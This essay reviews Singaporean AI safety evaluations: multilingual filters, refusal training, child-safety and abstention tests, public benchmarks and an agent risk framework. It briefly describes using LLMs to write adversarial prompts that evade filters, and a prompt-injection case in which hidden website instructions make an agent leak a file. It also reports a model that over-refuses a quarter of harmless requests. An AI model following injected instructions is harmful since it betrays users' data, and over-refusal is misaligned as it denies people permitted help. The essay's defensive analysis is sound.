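In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how they built RabakBench, whose name comes from a local word for "extreme". They started with comments from Singapore forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. One LLM then wrote further Singlish prompts to trick five existing filters, while a second looked for the filters' mistakes. A person removed prompts that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

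To choose which LLMs would label the texts, the team compared six models with six trained people on 50 examples. It left out one person at a time and checked whether the model agreed with the rest of the panel at least as well as that person did. The three best models then decided each label by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.70, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini then translated the 1,341 Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, bringing the total to 5,364 entries. Language experts prepared example translations to guide the model and checked a sample of the results.

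These choices favour LionGuard 2 in two ways. The three LLMs that labelled RabakBench also labelled LionGuard 2's training data, so the filter was trained and tested on labels from the same models. About a fifth of the benchmark's texts came from the attempts to trick five filters, which included the first LionGuard and filters from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not LionGuard 2.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 filters. Two recent general ones, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba and gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI, did far better than the rest. The 13 filters did not include LionGuard 2, but Tan and colleagues give its scores on the same benchmark. The table combines F1 scores from both papers.

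| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |

The general filters Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have caught up with LionGuard 2 on average. LionGuard 2 still leads in Singlish by about six points, but trails both in Malay and Tamil. Small differences mean little, because the average for Microsoft's filter differs by four points between the two papers. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are much larger than LionGuard 2's classifier, so cost and speed may still be reasons to prefer the local filter. Both general filters date from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap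 in Singlish further.

RabakBench is a poor guide to false alarms. About 77% of its texts are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every text would have an F1 score of about 87%. That score would beat both general filters and almost match LionGuard 2 in Singlish. An agency choosing between these filters would also need to know how often each blocks harmless messages.

Safety filters have a problem with false alarms in Singlish. Chua and colleagues cite a phrase about jumping onto the train tracks, which Singaporeans commonly use to express frustration. Most of the filters flagged it as serious self-harm. The researchers worry that people will give up Singlish if filters keep penalising it. But a filter that always allows the phrase would miss the rare person who means it.

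Chua and colleagues also overstate how poorly general filters handle Singlish. They contrast WildGuard's 86.1% on English tests with its 47.3% on RabakBench, but most of that drop comes from Malay and Tamil. On Singlish, WildGuard scored 78.9%. The 2026 abstract in the conference proceedings, by Chua, Tan, Ge and Lee, fits the figures better because it describes large differences between languages and between filters.

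### Training the model itself

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to refuse abusive requests in Singlish instead of building another filter. They used SEA-Lion, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 adapted for Southeast Asian languages. They turned forum comments from the first LionGuard's dataset into prompts and had GPT-4o write refusals to the unsafe ones. For the safe prompts, they kept SEA-Lion's own answers.

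They first trained the model to imitate the good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They then tried two ways of teaching it which answers to prefer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked as good or bad, so it can also learn from harmless prompts that have just one answer.

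The test used 12,500 unsafe prompts and 12,500 safe ones.

| Model | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SEA-Lion | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning and KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

Fine-tuning alone brought most of the improvement. DPO then made the model refuse almost a quarter of harmless requests, because its training data contained only unsafe prompts, where refusing was always right. When the team limited KTO to the same prompts, the model wrongly refused 30.6% of harmless requests. Including harmless examples in training seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Fine-tuning and KTO together lowered the model's scores on general ability tests by about 3% on average.

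Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate. The refusal and toxicity figures also conflict. If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and 8.7% of its answers were toxic, at least 8.3% of the answers were counted as both refusals and toxic. LionGuard classified the answers for toxicity, and a separate program identified most of the refusals. One of them was probably wrong in many of these cases. For example, LionGuard may have flagged refusals that repeated offensive words.

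### Tests from outside GovTech

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, the Thai institute VISTEC and the national AI programme AI Singapore, tests the broader argument across the region. It compares 20 models on matching prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the texts. On average, the models scored five to six points lower in the regional languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. That supports GovTech's concern about local languages, though the test doesn't include Singlish. GPT-4o lost less than three points on general safety prompts, so the gap seems to be smaller for more capable models.

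The same study offers some evidence that filters also misjudge what counts as harm in a particular place. One set of prompts asked for content that would encourage people to break local taboos or rules. GPT-4o scored 94.9 on general prompts in English but only 65.2 on these, also in English, so unfamiliar words can't explain the difference. The measure, a version of PR-AUC, tends to be lower when fewer of the prompts are harmful, which may account for part of the drop. Annotators also disagreed more about cultural topics. Some Thai annotators, for example, considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not, so even a local filter has to follow someone's view of what counts as harmful.

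Tasawong and colleagues fault RabakBench for relying on forum posts, which mostly show people talking to each other rather than to an AI. The same researchers later built their own filters, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). They trained them on about 870,000 synthetic texts per language, which LLMs wrote and labelled to fit particular countries and customs. The largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on prompts about Southeast Asian culture, ahead of every other filter in the comparison, including LionGuard 2. This is a second case of local training data helping, and again the same team built both the filter and the main test. The comparison also covered Thai, Burmese and other languages that LionGuard 2 was not built for, and left out Singlish, where LionGuard 2's lead still rests on tests its own developers ran.

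## The case for testing each application and limiting what agents can do

LionGuard can detect abusive messages, but it can't check whether a chatbot gives correct advice about health insurance. The Responsible AI team's second claim is that a model's general safety doesn't show that a particular government service is safe. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that most safety testing looks at the underlying model. An application adds its own instructions, documents and guardrails, and any of these can change how safe the answers are. The team therefore wants agencies to test the whole application.

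The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to Singapore's infocomm and media authority (IMDA), started a testing pilot based on the same belief. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient" for real applications. The pilot covered 17 applications. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications open to outside users. This describes what practitioners chose to do and doesn't show that their own tests caught more faults.

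### Six principles and human oversight

In its November 2025 explainer, published with an episode of its GovTech Decoded series, GovTech lists the six principles that Foo refers to:

- Safety: developing and using AI doesn't cause harm.
- Fairness: outputs are free of bias and discrimination.
- Robustness: systems perform reliably and as intended.
- Security and privacy: citizens' sensitive data stays protected.
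- Explainability: people can understand decisions that affect them.
- Transparency: others can trace how a system works and why it has its design.

GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook* is meant to provide the practical guidance that these lack, for government developers who want to launch AI products but worry about the risks. It advises them to identify risks at each stage of a system's life, test its outputs and add guardrails. It covers only technical matters and refers readers to the digital ministry's circulars for wider rules on LLMs.

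The explainer promises human oversight of every decision affecting citizens, meaning that AI supports an officer's judgement but doesn't replace it. Citizens should also be able to get the reasons for a decision in plain language. GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026), a guide for organisations in general, is less strict. It recommends a clear owner for each system, and people who can monitor, validate or intervene in critical areas. An officer who decides every benefit claim would meet both standards, but a manager who watches a dashboard would meet only the guide's.

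No officer reads a public chatbot's answers before residents do, so its safety depends mostly on what the agency tests before launch and filters afterwards.

### One chatbot from first test to live use

GovTech offers its testing tool, Litmus, and its guardrail tool, Sentinel, together as AI Guardian. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about health insurance.

Its developers would first list what could go wrong, such as false statements about cover, abusive replies or misuse for unrelated tasks. GovTech's Responsible AI team teaches this step in the talk *Building AI Responsibly Through Guardrails and Interpretability*, before covering testing and safeguards. The developers would then run Litmus, which sends the chatbot prompts meant to make it misbehave. Litmus can test both the bare model and the finished application, according to the United Nations Development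 Programme's article *Responsible AI* (2025). Comparing the two would show whether a fault came from the model or from something the agency added.

Suppose the report shows that the chatbot rejects abusive messages in English but answers some in Singlish, and that it writes computer code when asked. The developers could tighten its instructions and switch on Sentinel's filters for unsafe and irrelevant text. They would then run Litmus again, ideally alongside a set of ordinary questions to see how many the filters block.

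Once the chatbot is live, Sentinel checks each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the resident. It can flag, block or change a harmful answer. Litmus fits into developers' software release process, so the team could repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the documents.

Thian reports in *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* that GovTech's PlatformAI also gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel built in, so they don't have to set it up themselves. This applies Chang's argument for putting rules into the platform to safety filters. It also saves each agency from building its own filters. But a shared filter can't be used to check whether answers about one agency's insurance scheme are correct, so the agency still needs someone to write those tests.

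Litmus and Sentinel were still being piloted in August 2025. GovTech has described in some detail what they do, but has not published how many faults Litmus found, how many harmful answers Sentinel stopped or how many good ones it blocked.

### An off-topic filter built before there are users

The insurance chatbot has no users before launch, so its developers have no record of how people misuse it. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) proposes a way to build a filter without such a record.

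They begin by describing the problem in words. A message is off-topic if it is irrelevant to the purpose set out in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also list awkward cases, such as very short messages and deliberate attempts to get round the limits. Next, they have an LLM write examples. GPT-4o produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, balanced between on-topic and off-topic. Finally, they train a small classifier on such pairs to estimate

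p = P(off-topic | S, U)

where S is the system prompt and U is the user's message. The application refuses a message when p is above a chosen cut-off. Because the classifier reads the system prompt too, an agency can use it for a new chatbot without retraining it.

Chua and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. The cross-encoder reads the system prompt and message together, while the bi-encoder turns each into numbers separately and compares them. On 17,201 synthetic pairs kept out of training, the cross-encoder had an F1 score of 0.99 and the bi-encoder 0.97. A basic measure of similarity between the two texts scored 0.59. But GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the messages without training for the task, also scored 0.97. The small classifiers' main advantage is therefore speed, as each takes about 0.03 seconds per message on a single graphics chip.

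The ranking reversed on prompts that other researchers had collected, so a developer who had only the synthetic results would have picked the filter that did worse on them. The cross-encoder caught 68% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, a set of prompts written to make models ignore their safety rules, and the bi-encoder caught 82%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the cross-encoder caught 83% and the bi-encoder caught 99%.

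Even these tests were fairly easy. The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a random system prompt, so most of these prompts had nothing to do with the application's subject. If a resident asks the insurance chatbot how to fake a claim, the question is on topic, and this filter may well let it through.

Synthetic data also can't show how often real people go off topic, which affects what share of the filter's refusals are mistakes. The bi-encoder's precision of 0.99 and recall of 0.95 on balanced data imply that it wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate messages. If 200 out of 10,000 real messages were off-topic, it would catch 190 of them and also block roughly 94 legitimate ones. About a third of its refusals would be mistakes, even if real messages were as easy to classify as synthetic ones.

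GovTech has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024. In GovTech's user studies, system owners typically chose cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues recommend sampling real messages after launch and retraining the filter on them. They worked mainly in English, so an agency whose users write in Singlish or Tamil has particular reason to do this.

*Fence* (2026) offers some outside support for the method. In its experiments, small guardrail models trained on synthetic data for a particular use beat LLMs given simple prompts. But its procedure starts from seed data and compares the synthetic text with the originals, and a team with no real examples can't make that comparison.

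### What school chatbots refuse

Telling a chatbot to stick to its subject was also the best protection in the team's study of child safety. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) tested whether models refuse questions unsuitable for a child. They interviewed two primary-school teachers and read chat logs from classroom chatbots, including 26,525 prompts from a chatbot that several teachers had used. Pupils had asked about sex, bombs and pickpocketing a teacher, and one had asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?"

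The researchers then wrote 299 prompts on danger, sex, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use. They tested six models with four system prompts. The basic one described a teaching assistant for children, and the second described a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth added another to keep answers safe and age-appropriate. The table shows the share of the 299 prompts that each model refused.

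| Model | Basic | Maths tutor | Nothing irrelevant | Age-appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| R1 Distilled | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

This is the team's best evidence that the application matters as well as the model. GPT-4o mini refused either 4% or 97% of the same questions, depending on a few lines of instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are little help to a school choosing a model now.

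Adding the request for safe and appropriate answers made every model refuse less often. This is likely because the models tried to give child-friendly answers, and the LLM that marked the results counted any real engagement as a failure. One prompt was a question about how to fix an electric socket that isn't working. "Don't touch it, tell an adult" is a good reply, but the LLM might not have counted it as a refusal. For the pupil who asked about being a mistake, a flat refusal could be worse than a kind answer.

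*MinorBench* also contains no harmless questions, so a tutor that refused everything would get a perfect score. *CAREBench* (2026), a later test of risks to children, notes that it does not cover adults who use AI to harm children, and that neither experts nor parents validated it.

### Whether a chatbot admits that it doesn't know

The insurance chatbot could stay on topic, avoid offensive language and still invent a rule about cover. Many government chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in the agency's documents and gives them to the model with the user's question. If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot should say so.

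*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents KnowOrNot, a tool that tests whether a model says "I don't know" when the material it is given lacks the answer. An LLM breaks a document into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. The tool removes overlapping pairs so that only one fact can answer each question, then asks each question with that fact missing from the material. Any answer other than "I don't know" must come from the model's memory or a guess. Developers therefore don't need people to write reference answers, although the researchers still had people check a sample of the LLM's marking.

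GovTech technologists made 331 questions from Singapore's public information on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, and put them to GPT-4o. With a basic prompt and no documents, the model declined to answer 1.8% of the time. When given strict instructions to rely on the documents, along with the five entries most similar to each question, it declined 60.7% of the time.

When the model answered anyway, it was usually wrong. Even in that best set-up, only 33.1% of its answers were at least partly correct. The share of all questions that got a mostly wrong answer is

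(1 − a)(1 − f) = (1 − 0.607)(1 − 0.331) ≈ 0.26

where a is the share it declined and f is the share of its answers that were at least partly correct. A resident who asked about something missing from the documents would be misled about a quarter of the time. With the basic prompt and no documents, the figure is about 75%.

Fact-checking the answers afterwards did not reliably catch errors. Foo and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check them, and it rated 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. KnowOrNot's main test also doesn't measure how often strict instructions make a chatbot decline questions that its documents answer. An agency would have to test that separately, or it could launch a chatbot that declines too many questions to be useful.

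### The public scores

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* publishes results for many models on local safety, missing knowledge and fairness. The latest run, in August 2026, covered 79 models.

The safety test gives 50 prompts from RabakBench to models in four roles: a general chatbot, a physics tutor, a career adviser and a writer of job descriptions. It checks, for example, whether the physics tutor helps with improvised weapons, a request that an off-topic filter might miss. On average, models refused or safely redirected 87% of the prompts. The knowledge test uses KnowOrNot's 331 questions with a strict prompt, and scores how often a model declines to answer and how accurate it is when it answers. The average score was 58%.

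The fairness test grew out of an audit of Appraiser, a tool that drafts school testimonials. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes the audit. Models write testimonials for 3,520 invented students whose names suggest different genders and ethnic groups but whose records are otherwise the same. A regression estimates how much gender and ethnicity change the tone and the adjectives. The average score was 0.275, where 0 would mean no significant difference. The score is useful for ranking models but hard to interpret on its own.

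A good score on one test didn't guarantee a good score on another. Among the 50 models in the public ranking, the two that refused harmful prompts most often (96%) scored 58% on the missing-knowledge test. The two that did best on that test (70%) refused 88% and 86% of harmful prompts. Newer models weren't always stricter either. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus refused 84% of harmful prompts, while the older Qwen3.6 Plus refused 92%.

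Small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight. GovTech puts models that score 88% or above in the top third and those that score 84% or below in the bottom third. Even if each model gave 200 separate answers, 50 in each role, the margin of error would be about five points either way. The scores can help an agency draw up a shortlist of models, but they can't replace a Litmus test, because they were measured without the agency's own instructions and documents.

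### Tying each agent risk to a control

Because agents can act on their own mistakes, they need controls on what they do as well as on what they write. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework to help organisations decide which controls each agent needs. It traces risk to three sources:

- Components are the parts of a single agent: its LLM, tools, instructions and memory.
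- Design covers how agents connect to each other, what each has permission to do, and how people monitor them.
- Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own, such as searching the internet, running code or sending official letters.

The framework's main new idea is its emphasis on capabilities. Dozens of tools can search the web, and one tool may do many things, so a separate rule for each tool would soon be out of date. Capabilities change more slowly, and people without technical training can understand them.

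Each risk in the framework's list combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Every risk comes with technical controls at one of three levels. Teams must adopt the most basic controls, should adopt or adapt the standard ones, and can add the rest for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues work through an imaginary agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. Its components, design and capabilities bring up 38 possible risks. One is that a malicious website contains hidden instructions which the agent then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and in this example it must act if

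impact ≥ 3 and likelihood ≥ 4

Prompt injection scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so it needs controls. The framework recommends adding a guardrail that looks for these attacks, cleaning web text with a filter before it enters the prompt, and using a structured search service instead of copying whole web pages. Only 10 of the 38 risks score high enough to need controls, and those 10 lead to 17 controls.

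A second imaginary agent, Vibe Coder, builds and deploys simple web applications for people who can't program. It has 48 possible risks, of which 25 need controls, partly because the company in that example set a lower threshold. Which risks need controls depends heavily on judgement. If someone at Researcher's company rates a risk's likelihood as 3 instead of 4, that risk no longer needs controls.

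The researchers accept that some risk will remain after a team has applied the controls. A guardrail trained on past attacks may miss a new one, and two capabilities can be more dangerous together than apart. For example, an agent that reads websites and sends e-mail could follow an instruction hidden on a website and send out a confidential file. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the listed risks and controls are the right ones. The framework gives teams an orderly way to think about agents, but there is no evidence so far that teams who use it have fewer accidents.

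The process may also struggle to keep up with the number of agents. Developers would declare their agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a form for a central team to check, and that team would also regularly update the list of risks. Public healthcare staff alone created over 12,000 agents in just over two months on a platform called AgentSea, according to Synapxe's *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform*. Checking that many forms at half an hour each would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of one person's work. The team could realistically check only the riskier agents and a sample of the others, so it would rely on developers to fill in the forms honestly and accurately.

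### A register of agents for public officers

GovTech plans to keep a register of agents as part of its AI Assistant Desk. The register would at least show a central team which agents exist. In a Straits Times report carried by The Star in June 2026, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the agency wanted customisable rules, approved tools and a register to give it better visibility and security. In a Business Times commentary, *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers*, Fon (2026) took the plan as a sign that the government no longer sees agents as experiments.

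GovTech could use the register to find out whom to ask after a mistake. To prevent mistakes, the suite could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and limit how many people receive a message. These limits would stay in place when an agency added or replaced an outside company's AI tool.

Such limits are more dependable than a classifier for the actions they cover. A classifier is sometimes wrong, but an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, however someone manipulates it. The limits also block useful work, since an agent that can't e-mail outsiders can't reply to a resident. An agency that wants an agent to send replies would have to lift the limit for that agent, and would then need the tests and filters again.
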